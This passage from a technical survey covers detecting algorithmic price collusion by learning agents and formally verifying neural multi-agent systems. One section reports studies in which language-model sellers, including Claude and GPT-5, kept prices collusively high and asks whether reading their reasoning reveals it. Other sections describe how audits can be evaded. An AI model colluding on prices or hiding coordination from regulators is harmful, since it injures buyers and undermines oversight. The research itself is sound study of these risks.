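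Another is that every equilibrium is competitive, which is A-Nash with φ = G ¬*high*. This holds for a single round of the pricing game, but not if the game is repeated and the sellers care enough about the future. Let δ be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, so that a profit earned *t* rounds from now counts δᵗ times as much as one earned today. Suppose both sellers follow the grim trigger strategy, which charges High until somebody charges Low and then charges Low forever. Compare a seller's total profit if it keeps charging High with its profit if it undercuts now:

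keep charging High: 6 + 6δ + 6δ² + … = 6/(1 − δ)
undercut: 8 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 8 + 3δ/(1 − δ)

Undercutting does not pay if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives

6 ≥ 8(1 − δ) + 3δ = 8 − 5δ, so δ ≥ 0.4

The threat is credible because neither seller can gain by switching to High alone once both charge Low. No harsher punishment exists, because a seller can always secure 3 per round by charging Low. So if δ is below 0.4, no equilibrium has both sellers charging High in every round. The experiments below mostly use δ = 0.95, where keeping to High is worth 120 and undercutting is worth 65.

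This is an example of the folk theorem, which shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of payoffs in equilibrium. A-Nash would therefore reject the pricing game whenever δ is at least 0.4, even if the sellers always charge Low. E-Nash does not help either, because always charging Low is an equilibrium for every δ, so "some equilibrium is competitive" is true even when the sellers collude. A useful definition has to depend on the policies the sellers actually follow.

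### Definitions based on actual policies

Economists usually measure collusion with an index that is 0 if the sellers earn the one-round equilibrium profit and 1 if they earn the monopoly profit. In the pricing game, this collusion index is (average profit − 3)/(6 − 3). Some studies calculate it from prices instead of profits.

A definition closer to the theory of repeated games requires that sellers punish a price cut and that prices then recover. The last definition uses regret, which is how much more a seller would have earned by charging a different price if its rival's prices had stayed the same. In each round of the pricing game, a seller earns 2 less by charging High than by charging Low, whichever price its rival charges.

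The table applies these definitions to four pairs of identical policies. The one-round punisher charges High in the first round and whenever both sellers charged the same price in the previous round. Otherwise, it charges Low.

| Both sellers' policy | Collusion index | Response to a cut | Regret per round | Equilibrium if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always Low | 0 | no High price to defend | 0 | always |
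| always High | 1 | no punishment | 2 | never |
| grim trigger | 1 | punishment, no recovery | 2 | δ ≥ 0.4 |
| one-round punisher | 1 | punishment, then recovery | 2 | δ ≥ 2/3 |

Buyers pay the same high price in the last three rows, but only the one-round punisher meets the punishment definition. Grim trigger, the textbook collusive strategy, does not meet it because prices never recover. Without the recovery requirement, the definition would include grim trigger but still exclude sellers who always charge High.

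The punishment definition also doesn't require the punishment to deter undercutting. Against the one-round punisher, a seller who cuts its price earns 2 more now and 3 less in the next round, so the cut is profitable if δ is below 2/3. With δ = 0.5, the pair meets the definition even though each seller would profit from undercutting.

Another weakness of the index is that it can depend on where play starts. Two grim-trigger sellers who start after a round of Low prices charge Low forever and have an index of 0. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) reports 101 equilibria in a game with three prices. In 28 of them, the largest group of starting states leads to competitive prices, but 27 of those 28 contain a grim trigger that would sustain a higher price if play started there. A verifier should therefore calculate the index from every starting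 state.

### Checking for punishment on 225 states

Take the market with two sellers, 15 prices and one round of memory, which has 225 joint states. Let *usual* be true if both charged the prices that they normally settle on, and let *low₂* be true if seller 2 charged less than usual. To test for punishment, force seller 1 to cut its price once and check this formula from the resulting state:

X(*low₂* ∧ F *usual*)

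It means that seller 2 lowers its price in the next round and that both sellers later return to their usual prices.

If both policies are frozen and deterministic, every state has exactly one successor, so a path must repeat a state within 225 steps and then cycle. Following the path to that point decides the formula exactly. From a given pair of usual prices, each seller can switch to 14 other prices, so checking all 28 one-round deviations takes at most 6,300 steps. If the policies randomise, a probabilistic model checker can calculate the probability that the formula holds.

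Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello made this kind of test famous in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), in a market of this size. Their sellers used Q-learning, in which each agent keeps a table estimating the long-run profit from each price in each state and updates an estimate whenever it tries that price. The agent often tries random prices at first and does so less over time. The one-round equilibrium price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92.

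The agents learned to charge well above the equilibrium price. When Calvano and colleagues forced one agent to undercut for a single round, the other lowered its price too, and then both prices recovered. The researchers interpreted this as a scheme of reward and punishment. When they paired agents from different training runs, profits fell from 85% of the possible gain to about 20%, though further learning partly restored them.

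Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of agents. They froze the policies and calculated the results exactly on the 225 states:

| Finding | Number of pairs, out of 1,024 |
|---|---|
| the rival lowers its price after a forced cut | 1,013 |
| prices return to their usual level after a forced cut | 1,006 |
| the rival lowers its price after a forced increase | 960 |
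| all 225 states lead to the same usual prices | 914 |
| a forced one-round cut does not pay | 946 |
| neither agent could gain by changing its policy | 1 |

The first two rows confirm the original finding and imply that at least 995 pairs satisfy the punishment formula. But in 914 pairs, prices return to the usual level from every possible state, so their recovery after a price cut is not evidence that the pair responds to cuts in particular. Even pairs with random tables returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials.

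The response to price increases is weaker evidence against punishment, because a grim-trigger seller could react to any departure from the agreed prices, including an increase. The last row of the table is the strongest evidence against it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso computed each agent's best reply to its partner's frozen policy and found that switching to it would have raised the agent's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. They conclude that prices stay high because the agents never try the profitable deviations.

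Two further experiments support this. When the researchers paired agents from different runs without further learning, the average index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. When they paired agents with a grim-trigger opponent that started at a high price, 77% of the agents undercut it within four rounds and never got the high price back. The agents' tables could have represented a punishment strategy, since the researchers wrote two such strategies into tables of the same size.

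Punishment still plays some role, because it makes the simplest deviation unprofitable in 92% of pairs, but it does not deter the best deviation. Training length explains part of the gap, though five pairs trained until their policies were stable, as in the original study, could still gain 10.4% on average by deviating.

The number of colluding pairs depends heavily on the definition. The average index is 0.67, and at least 97% of pairs satisfy the punishment formula. If collusion requires high prices that are also an equilibrium, at most one pair colludes.

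Eschenbaum and Meylahn look for collusion in the shape of the same kind of graph, without using prices, costs or demand. In a typical punishment scheme, most states lead back to the usual prices through a single punishment state. They measured how many states share such a bottleneck, along with related features, in 1,800 pairs of Q-learning agents. The three main measures had absolute correlations of 0.57 to 0.67 with the collusion index. These correlations are strong enough to help a regulator decide whom to investigate, but far too weak to certify whether agents are colluding.

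These results may not carry over to other markets. With 200 possible prices instead of 15, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found an average index of only 0.23 after the same amount of training. *Beyond Human Intervention* (Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz, 2025) found that it is difficult for both agents to earn high profits if they use different learning settings.

### High prices when punishment is impossible

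*Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning sellers can sustain high prices without punishment. Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, tested a related idea in a randomised experiment. Four agents traded in pairs over 8,000 rounds, with 33 possible prices. The experiment varied whether agents kept the same partner or repeatedly got a new one, whether they saw their rival's prices, and whether they could send messages. Each of the eight combinations was run five times, for 40 runs in total. Each agent included a small language model, but a Q-learning table set the prices.

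Keeping the same partner raised the collusion index by 0.27 on average over training (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.35). The effect was positive in all 20 pairs of matched runs. Arslan and colleagues had preregistered this comparison.

The most important result for the definition of collusion comes from a breakdown of the data that was not preregistered. When agents could not see their rival's prices, the average index was 0.53 with a permanent partner and 0.23 with changing partners. An agent that cannot see a price cut cannot punish it, so the punishment formula would miss these high prices. With permanent partners, a large price cut would have raised profit immediately and drawn no response in 80% of the tested situations.

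One possible explanation is that partners learn from the same sequence of prices. If both happen to charge high prices at the same time, both earn well, and both raise their estimates of how well those prices pay. Only about half of the predictions the team derived from this explanation were correct, even when judged only on direction.

The test for punishment was inconclusive where agents could see their rival's prices, because a seller that picks the most profitable reply to its rival's last price also lowers its own price after a cut. This ordinary reaction accounted for a third to a half of what looked like punishment in these settings. A better formula would count seller 2's price as punishment only if it is below the most profitable reply. This would reduce false positives but would not help when prices are hidden.

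### Two kinds of regret

Regret does not depend on punishment. Let uₜ(q) be the profit that a seller would have made in round t by charging q, given what its rivals charged in that round, and let pₜ be the price it actually charged. Over T rounds, there are two common measures:

external regret = max over q of (1/T) Σₜ [uₜ(q) − uₜ(pₜ)]
swap regret = max over σ of (1/T) Σₜ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)]

External regret compares the seller's record with the best single price. For swap regret, σ can give each price its own replacement, such as 3 for 4 and 8 for 10. Since σ can also replace every price with the same one, swap regret is at least as high as external regret.

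In the pricing game, the best replacement is always Low, so the two measures are equal. The sellers described earlier, who charge High with probability 0.9 after both charged High and 0.2 otherwise, each charge High in about 32% of rounds and have a regret of about 0.64 per round. However, a seller that switched to always charging Low would earn 4.00 instead of 3.97, because its rival would then charge High less often. Regret is useful here because it ignores this reaction, so it is high for a seller that gives up profit now to keep its rival's price high later.

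With more than two prices, low external regret does not rule out collusion. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, prove this for a market where two sellers have no costs and every buyer buys from one of them. A seller with price p gets a share e^(−p)/(e^(−p) + e^(−r)) of the sales if its rival charges r. The competitive price is 2. To apply their construction, suppose that both sellers charge 4 in 100 out of every 104 rounds and both charge 100 in the other four. The table shows what one seller would have earned with other prices:

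| Seller's prices | Average profit per round |
|---|---|
| the same as its rival's, as described | 3.85 |
| always 3.2 | 2.25 |
| always 95.5 | 3.63 |
| 3.2 in place of 4, and 95.5 in place of 100 | 5.76 |

No single fixed price would have earned the seller more than it did, so its external regret is not positive, even though it always charged at least twice the competitive price. The rare rounds at 100 are so profitable that a seller who always undercut 4 would lose more in those rounds than it gained in the others. Swap regret is about 1.9 per round, because it compares the seller's profit with what it would have earned by undercutting each of the two prices.

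Learning algorithms with low external regret can converge to such a pattern, but common ones may not. When Nisan and Zerah simulated the market from the Q-learning experiments, two standard low-regret algorithms reached competitive prices.

### Learners that avoid dominated actions

Nisan and Zerah then identify a property that does rule out high prices. An action is empirically dominated if some other action would have earned strictly more in almost every past round. A learner is domination-avoiding if, whatever its opponents do, it almost never plays such actions in the long run. More precisely, for every ε > 0 there must be an *s* > 0 such that the learner eventually spends at most a fraction ε of its rounds on actions that another action would have outperformed in at least a fraction 1 − *s* of earlier rounds.

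In the pricing game, Low earns more than High in every round, so a domination-avoiding seller eventually almost never charges High. With more prices, the argument works in stages. The highest prices do worse than some lower price whatever the rival charges, so both sellers abandon them. The next-highest prices are then dominated too. Very low prices are eliminated the same way, starting from the lowest. Nisan and Zerah prove that for two identical sellers with the standard demand model, the surviving prices differ from the competitive price by at most twice the largest gap between neighbouring prices.

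The theorem covers many standard algorithms, including all those that guarantee vanishing swap regret. Memory alone does not exempt an algorithm, because one that runs a separate domination-avoiding learner for each remembered situation is itself domination-avoiding. The theorem does not cover Q-learning agents, because they optimize for future as well as immediate profit and so can learn to avoid a price cut that raises profit now but leads to a price war.

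This result applies only if both sellers are domination-avoiding. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows that a seller can steer a rival that uses a standard domination-avoiding algorithm into high prices that benefit both, while both have vanishing external regret. The theorem also assumes that the sellers keep learning, so it does not apply to a policy frozen early in training.

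Finally, it has no time limit. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (*How language model agents reshape price competition*, October 2026) found that, when sellers offer identical products, algorithms that observe only their own profits needed between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to settle near competitive prices. With a price change every ten minutes, 100,000 rounds take almost two years. One popular algorithm, UCB, still charged close to the maximum price against a copy of itself after 10 million rounds. UCB is not among the algorithms that Nisan and Zerah list as domination-avoiding.

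### Auditing regret from sales data

In 2024, Hartline, Long and Zhang proposed low swap regret as a legal definition of non-collusion. A seller can meet this definition on its own, and a regulator can test for it without seeing the seller's algorithm. The seller records its price, its sales and the probability with which it chose each price. Because the seller randomises its prices, the regulator can estimate how much the seller would have sold at other prices, and use this to estimate its regret.

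The 2025 version by Hartline, Wang and Zhang also works if a seller never uses some prices. For those prices, the auditor assumes the highest sales consistent with the data, which puts the burden of proof on the seller. The auditor knows only a range for the seller's costs and uses the value in that range that makes regret lowest.

That last step creates a loophole, because a high price can look competitive for a seller with high costs. Hartline and colleagues simulated two Q-learning sellers that usually ended up charging 0.60 and 0.65, while the most profitable equilibrium has prices of 0.50 and 0.55. Seller 1's true cost was 0.1, and its estimated regret at that cost was about 0.012. If the auditor considered a cost of 0.3 plausible, the estimate fell to about 0.003, so the seller would pass an audit with a threshold of 0.006. To close the loophole, the auditor would have to investigate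 costs separately.

The audit can also fail sellers that do not collude. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that high swap regret can result from statistical mistakes as well as from a learned collusive strategy. Hartline and colleagues argue that failing sellers for such mistakes is acceptable because better algorithms are readily available. The amount of data required is a more serious problem. Their theoretical bound for 95% confidence in the simulated market is more than 10¹⁴ rounds, compared with the million they simulated.

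Unlike model checking, the audit covers only what happened. A seller who tosses a coin to choose between a collusive and a competitive algorithm passes if the toss selects the competitive one. Hartline and colleagues accept this consequence and prove that observed data alone cannot support a definition of non-collusion based on the algorithm itself. A regulator with access to the frozen policies could examine both algorithms.

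Some recent laws and proposals instead restrict the exchange of information between pricing algorithms or require the algorithms to be independent. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that such rules can also ban competitive learning. They prove that in some games, algorithms with vanishing swap regret unavoidably create useful information about each other's actions. This is a good argument against banning all such information, but they do not show that the effect arises in every market. In the pricing game, for example, both sellers would learn to charge Low.

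### Language models as sellers

Whether language models keep prices high depends on how the seller uses them. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues compared several setups for sellers with identical products. Models kept prices high against copies of themselves when they read a detailed record of recent rounds, including their rival's prices, and chose a new price every round. Prices moved towards the competitive level when the models instead received a summary of their own profits and chose a probability distribution over prices every 25 rounds. A test of one setup is therefore weak evidence about another, even with the same model.

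Language models can also write out their reasoning before they choose a price, which a regulator could read. In September 2026, Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, examined whether this would reveal collusion. They had nine models set prices for 300 rounds, with two or three copies of the same model competing. They then extracted the causes and effects that each model mentioned in its reasoning, such as its rival's price affecting its own, and compared them with statistical relationships in the actual data. The table shows some of the results, where 1 is a perfect match between stated and actual relationships:

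| Model | Collusion index, two sellers | Collusion index, three sellers | Match, two sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −1.57 | 0.67 |

A negative index means that the sellers earned less than in the competitive equilibrium. Across all nine models with two sellers, the index did not correlate significantly with the match. GPT-5 described the relationships most accurately but still charged high prices.

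Lee and Park conclude that monitoring a model's reasoning is not enough to detect collusion, but their evidence supports a narrower claim, that accurate reasoning does not indicate competitive pricing. They also compared the models' stated intentions with their prices and found that the Claude models stated cooperative intentions when they priced cooperatively. Lee and Park acknowledge that a regulator could have identified the coordination from this text. The study is also small, with six runs per model for three sellers, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

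### Strategic logics and trained pricing agents

Searches of research preprints found no study that applies ATL, rPATL or rational verification to trained pricing agents. The closest work is by Eschenbaum and Meylahn and by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, who analyse frozen Q-learning policies exactly. Both teams build the same kind of model that a model checker would, though neither uses a strategic logic.

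Existing tools could do most of this analysis for policies with 225 joint states. The collusion index is a long-run average on a Markov chain, the punishment test is a temporal formula, and the best deviation is the solution of a Markov decision process. A strategic logic would add the most in markets with three or more sellers, where it could be used to check what two sellers can achieve together against the frozen policies of the rest.

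Researchers have proposed certifying that pricing algorithms do not collude. Hartline, Wang and Zhang list a rule under which a regulator publishes formal specifications of non-collusion and sellers must submit proofs that their algorithms meet them. *Theory Under Construction* (2026) describes a tool that would query a pricing algorithm with artificial market histories, fit a model to its answers and produce a certificate that a computer can check. The certificate would be reliable only to the extent that the fitted model matches the algorithm.

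The main obstacle to checking the algorithm itself is its size. Real pricing algorithms may use data on demand, stock levels and the season as well as past prices. Hartline, Long and Zhang argue that a regulator could not test even a small share of the possible inputs, and that the source code of a neural network reveals little about its behaviour. They also cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a warning that a seller could hide collusion in inputs the regulator never tries.

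## Neural networks encoded exactly in the game

A constraint solver can check every possible input to a neural network at once, which a regulator cannot do by trying them individually. The verifier translates the network into linear inequalities, adds the rules of the game and the property, and checks whether any assignment of numbers satisfies all of these constraints. The translation also covers states made of real numbers, such as altitudes and speeds, whereas querying a policy state by state works only if the states are discrete.

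### One neuron as a set of constraints

The method suits networks of ReLU neurons, which are among the most common. Such a neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs x = max(0, z). The output follows one linear rule when z is negative and another when z is positive, so a variable δ that is either 0 or 1 can select the rule. If z must lie between a negative number l and a positive number u, these constraints describe the neuron exactly, as Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2021) explain in *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments*:

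x ≥ 0
x ≥ z
x ≤ u · δ
x ≤ z − l · (1 − δ)

Take a neuron with two inputs a and b between 0 and 1, and let z = 2a − 3b + 1. The lowest possible z is −2 and the highest is 3, so the last two constraints become x ≤ 3δ and x ≤ z + 2(1 − δ). The table shows how the constraints leave only the correct output:

| a | b | z | With δ = 0 | With δ = 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 1.5, impossible | x ≤ 1.5 and x ≥ 1.5 | 1.5 |
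| 0.5 | 1 | −1 | x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0 | x ≤ −1 and x ≥ 0, impossible | 0 |

To check whether this neuron can output 2.5 or more when b is at least 0.3, we add the constraints x ≥ 2.5 and b ≥ 0.3 without fixing the values of a and b. The solver finds no solution among the infinitely many possible inputs, because z is at most 2 − 0.9 + 1 = 2.1.

This kind of problem is called a mixed-integer linear program. A network with n neurons needs up to n binary variables, which allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. Deciding whether a ReLU network can produce an output in a given set is NP-complete. Solvers rule out most combinations early, especially if l and u are close to the true limits. If l is positive, the neuron is always on and needs no binary variable.

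### From one step to k steps

In 2020, Akintunde and colleagues introduced VENMAS, the first tool for checking what coalitions can achieve when the agents contain neural networks. Its basic formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Xᵏ φ means that coalition C can make φ true at step k.

Suppose two pilots each choose between two accelerations every second, a₁ or a₂ for pilot 1 and b₁ or b₂ for pilot 2. Pilot 1 can ensure safety after one second from state s if these constraints have a solution:

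δ₁ + δ₂ = 1
if δᵢ = 1, then t₁ = next(s, aᵢ, b₁) and t₂ = next(s, aᵢ, b₂)
t₁ and t₂ are both safe

The binary variables express "there is a choice for pilot 1", and the two copies of the next state express "for all replies of pilot 2". The function *next* stands for the aircraft's movement and all the neuron constraints of the networks that observe the result. To cover two seconds, the encoding repeats these lines from t₁ and from t₂, with new binary variables for each, so pilot 1 can react to what pilot 2 did.

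A solution would show only that pilot 1 can ensure safety from one initial state, but a safety claim must hold for all of them. VENMAS therefore encodes the negation of the claim, searching for an initial state from which pilot 2 can respond to whatever pilot 1 does and bring about an unsafe state at step k. If there is no solution, the property holds for every initial state, and any solution is a concrete counterexample.

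In this search, every option of pilot 1 at every step needs its own copy of the later state. Five steps need 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 copies, each with its own network constraints. The exact complexity of the verification problem is open, but it is PSPACE-hard and lies in coNEXPTIME, which means a computer that guesses a violation correctly can confirm it in exponential time.

### Two aircraft on a near-collision course

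The test case for VENMAS is a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Each of two aircraft carries nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory. Each network has four inputs (the relative altitude, both climb rates and the time until the aircraft are horizontally close), seven hidden layers of 45 neurons each, and nine outputs that score the possible new advisories. Every second, the system issues the advisory with the highest score. That advisory determines which accelerations the pilot may choose.

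The aircraft are safe if their altitudes differ by more than 100 feet. At the start they are closer than that, with aircraft 1 descending and aircraft 2 climbing, and they have 25 seconds until they are horizontally close. The table shows how long VENMAS took to decide ⟨⟨1⟩⟩Xᵏ *safe* when it put everything into a single program, with a limit of one hour:

| Steps k | Aircraft 2 starts 30 feet below | 10 feet above | 50 feet above | 90 feet above |
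|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 seconds | 0.08 seconds | 0.05 seconds | 0.04 seconds |
| 2 | 0.53 seconds | 4.2 seconds | 0.16 seconds | 0.16 seconds |
| 3 | 5 minutes | 17 minutes | 0.67 seconds | 0.85 seconds |
| 4 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 3.2 seconds | 3.4 seconds |
| 5 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 9.6 seconds | 9.2 seconds |

VENMAS can also create a separate program for each combination of choices and solve the programs one by one or in parallel. For the start at 30 feet below, solving them one by one cut the time for three steps from five minutes to one, but this version never finished four steps from any start. Akintunde and colleagues suggest that separate programs are faster when a counterexample exists, because the tool can stop at the first one it finds, and that a single program is faster when none exists.

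They also checked a weaker property, that pilot 2 has no strategy for preventing safety. As in matching pennies, this can be true even if pilot 1 has no strategy that guarantees safety. The times were similar.

These checks cover only five steps, or five of the 25 seconds, and the starting states in each check differ only in relative altitude, by at most four feet. The formula applies to step k alone, so the aircraft could be too close again one second later. The encoding is mathematically exact, but the solver rounds numbers and accepts constraint violations of up to one millionth.

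The networks in this study are used only for perception. They turn altitudes and speeds into advisories, and the pilots remain free to choose among the permitted accelerations. A positive result therefore shows that some way of flying is safe, but not whether a trained autopilot would fly that way. In principle, the same framework could represent a trained policy if the network's output left only one permitted action. Doing this for every agent outside a coalition would test whether those agents' frozen policies prevent harm, but the aircraft study did not include such a test.

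VENMAS also gives the pilots too much information. A pilot's own state contains only a climb rate and the last advisory, but the encoding, like ordinary ATL, lets pilot 1 make a separate choice in every state of the whole system, so pilot 1 can react to the other aircraft's exact altitude. A proof that pilot 1 can stay safe may therefore rely on facts the pilot could not observe.

### Dividing a continuous space into regions

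*Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022) defines a type of game with probabilities and unlimited time, neither of which VENMAS handles. Each agent perceives a continuous environment through a neural network that sorts its observations into finitely many classes. The agents also have internal states, which can change at random.

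Value iteration normally stores one number per state, which is impossible when there are infinitely many states. The solution is to divide the state space into regions that each need only one number. For example, a car is on a road of length 4, and a classifier reports which of four cells of length 1 the car is in. The car moves 0.5 left or right in each step, and its reward depends only on its cell.

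The four cells are too coarse as regions, because a car that moves right enters the next cell only if it starts in the right half of its cell. The algorithm therefore splits every cell in half. Each move then takes a whole half-cell onto another half-cell, so these eight regions are enough. In a game, the algorithm picks one point in each region, solves the matrix game there, and uses the result for the whole region.

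For a ReLU classifier, the regions are polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides, and linear programming can intersect them and trace them back through a move. The method needs several restrictions:

- There are two agents, or two coalitions, with directly opposed goals.
- Perceptions and rewards are constant within each of finitely many regions.
- The environment's response to a joint action is deterministic or has finitely many random outcomes, and tracing a region back through it gives finitely many regions.
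- Later rewards count less than earlier ones.
- Strategies can depend on the full state, including what the networks do not report.

Yan and colleagues tested the method on two cars in a square car park with sides of length 4. One car tries to park, and the other tries to crash into it. Each car again moves 0.5 per step, so its position falls into one of 8 × 8 regions. The two cars therefore have 4,096 combinations of regions for each parking spot the first car may be aiming for. The prototype took 64 minutes. Steps of 0.3 would eventually create a boundary at every multiple of 0.1, raising the number of combinations to 2.56 million.

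The classifier in the solved game divided the square along straight grid lines. Yan and colleagues also computed the regions for a ReLU network with ten neurons, but they do not report solving the game with that network. The experiment is therefore evidence that the region method works, but not that it can handle the irregular regions of a realistic network.

Discounting guarantees that value iteration converges, but it is poorly suited to safety. Each step of delay multiplied a reward's weight by 0.6, so a crash ten steps ahead counted 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, as much as an immediate one. In some positions where the first car could not avoid a crash, its computed strategy was to drive away and crash later.

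### Equilibrium strategies for the same aircraft

Equilibrium strategies bring these two aircraft to a safe distance sooner than worst-case strategies do. Yan, Santos and colleagues (2022) found this in *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* by giving each pilot a separate goal.

The team's program starts from one fixed state, builds the tree of everything that can happen within the time limit, and runs the networks at each point instead of translating them into constraints. This works for any kind of network, but the result covers only that starting state, whereas VENMAS covers a continuous range of them. The tree also grows quickly. When the pilots' trust in the advisories could change at random, a four-second limit produced 36,639 states, and the model took 25 minutes to build.

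In a second version, the pilots also cared about fuel and about their trust in the system. With time limits of two and three seconds, they always followed the advisories. With four seconds, they ignored 20% to 25% of them, depending on how uncertain their trust was, and ended up 199 feet apart, below the 200-foot safety limit. Checking the networks alone would not reveal this, because the outcome depends on what the pilots want.

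The paper also proves that choosing the best equilibrium separately in each state, as PRISM-games does, can give an arbitrarily bad overall result. Suppose the second stage of a game has two equilibria, with payoffs (0, 8) and (5, 2). The method selects the first because its total is higher. But agent 1 would get nothing in the second stage, so it would avoid that stage, which can leave the two agents with a very low total. If the agents expected (5, 2), agent 1 would enter the second stage and the total would be 7.

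A single optimisation over the whole tree finds the best equilibrium, but its size grows exponentially with the number of steps. Yan and colleagues therefore improve one path through the tree at a time and keep the rest fixed. The total payoff never falls, though the method may not reach the best equilibrium.

### Agents with memory

A recurrent network carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next, so its action can depend on everything it has observed. In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) verify systems of several agents controlled by such networks. The environment may respond to the agents' actions in any of several ways, and the property being checked must hold on every path that can result.

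The method accepts any formula of linear temporal logic about the environment, including nested ones such as F G. For formulas with a step limit, it first tries a fast approximation that tracks only the lowest and highest possible value of each neuron. One of the paper's examples shows the weakness of this approach. A small network takes two inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1 and updates its memory m to

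max(0, max(0, x₂ − x₁) − (x₁ + x₂) + m)

The first inner term lies between 0 and 1, and the sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2. Because both depend on the same inputs, the first term can never exceed the sum, so m always stays at 0. Treating them separately ignores this dependence and allows m to grow by 1 in every step. When the approximation is inconclusive, the tool switches to exact constraints like those in VENMAS and uses the approximate limits to remove binary variables.

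Verification without a step limit is undecidable in general, so the tool combines three searches that may each end without a result:

| Search | "Always" formulas | "Eventually" formulas |
|---|---|---|
| follow all paths for k steps | can refute | can prove |
| find a loop that never reaches the goal | no use | can refute |
| find an invariant | can prove | can refute |

A loop must return to the same environment state and the same hidden states, since otherwise the agents might act differently the second time. To find an invariant, the tool either adds reachable states until it finds no new ones, or starts with all states and removes some until all that remain have the required property.

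In one experiment, a cart had to keep a pole balanced forever. For a policy with two recurrent layers of 16 units, the tool proved this in 5 to 12 seconds for each of four limits on the pole's tilt. For a policy with one layer of 16 units, it refuted the property in under three seconds. With one layer of 32 units, two of the four checks timed out after 10,000 seconds, so network size is not the only thing that makes verification hard.

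The largest network had two recurrent layers of 32 units and controlled a simulated spacecraft during landing. The table compares three methods for checking whether its tilt is below a limit of π/20 after a given number of steps:

| Steps | Method from 2019 | Method from 2023 | Hosseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 seconds | 6.7 seconds | under 0.1 seconds |
| 3 | 7.3 minutes | 27 seconds | 14 seconds |
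| 5 | 2.2 hours | 80 seconds | 50 seconds |
| 10 | out of time | 37 minutes | 9 minutes |

Hosseini and colleagues describe the improvement over the previous best method as an order of magnitude. It is about fourfold at ten steps but much larger in the first steps, where the fast approximation often suffices.

The systems of two and four agents used smaller networks, with two layers of eight units each. The time limits in the formulas went up to nine steps, and the running time grew almost exponentially with the limit.

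The method has no coalition operator, so it cannot determine whether a supervisor could have prevented harm with a different policy, or whether a group can force harm against opponents who are free to respond. It can still help verify coalition safety if the agents outside the coalition have frozen policies. One could then treat the coalition's members as part of the unpredictable environment, and a proof of G ¬*harm* would show that the outsiders' policies prevent harm whatever the coalition does. The method also does not model probabilities, so a safety property fails if even one unlikely gust of wind can tip the spacecraft too far.

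### Network sizes and horizons in 2026

The networks in the aircraft study are the largest in any of the exact methods described here, with about 13,000 parameters each. VENMAS reached five steps with them only from the two easier starts. The recurrent networks are smaller, but the checks on them reach ten steps or more and sometimes cover all time.

In July 2026, Marzari and colleagues listed long horizons and modern network architectures among the problems that require new verification frameworks. Farooq and Iqbal consider direct verification of neural policies intractable, so they check decision trees instead of their drones' networks.

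Exact encoding is even less feasible for language models. A model with 32 billion parameters is more than two million times as large as one of the aircraft networks. The attention layers of a language model also multiply quantities that both depend on the input. No finite set of linear pieces can represent such a product exactly, so the encoding would have to approximate it.

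## Guarantees from approximate models and samples

Most trained systems are too large to encode exactly. The alternatives are to check a simpler model of the system, or to run the system many times and count the failures. Either way, the result applies to the trained system only if the error is bounded. Some of these bounds are strong, but others are too weak to support the conclusions researchers draw from them.

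### Decision trees that imitate networks

Farooq and Iqbal trained five drones to capture three targets on a 20×20 grid, in episodes of up to 200 steps. For each drone, they fitted a decision tree with about 1,800 branching points to 100,000 recorded decisions. On 20,000 other decisions, the trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9% of the time, or 78.2% if they had only the raw observations instead of hand-designed features such as the distance to the nearest target.

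The team used PRISM to check 18 properties of the trees, and 16 held, including all five safety properties. For example, the probability of a collision during an episode was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%. In one of the two failures, the drones captured all three targets in 43.8% of episodes, below the required 50%.

A match of 97.9% sounds close, but an episode contains many decisions. If the mismatches were independent, a tree would agree with its network throughout a 200-step episode with probability

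0.979²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.014

So only about 1.4% of full-length episodes would match throughout for a single drone, and the probability that all five match would be less than one in a billion.

Most mismatches are probably harmless, and only 7% of them occurred when another drone was within two cells. But if these close-range mismatches were independent, at least one would occur in about a quarter of a drone's full-length episodes, since 1 − (1 − 0.07 · 0.021)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.25. The match rate alone is therefore not enough to conclude that collisions stay below 1%.

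Farooq and Iqbal do prove a bound that needs no independence. If the tree's probability of harm is p̂, an episode has H steps and the mismatch rate is ε, the network's probability of harm is at most

p̂ + H · ε = 0.003 + 200 · 0.021 ≈ 4.2

A probability cannot exceed 1, so this bound is uninformative, as the paper acknowledges. Proving a collision probability below 1% this way would require the trees to match the networks on at least 99.9965% of decisions.

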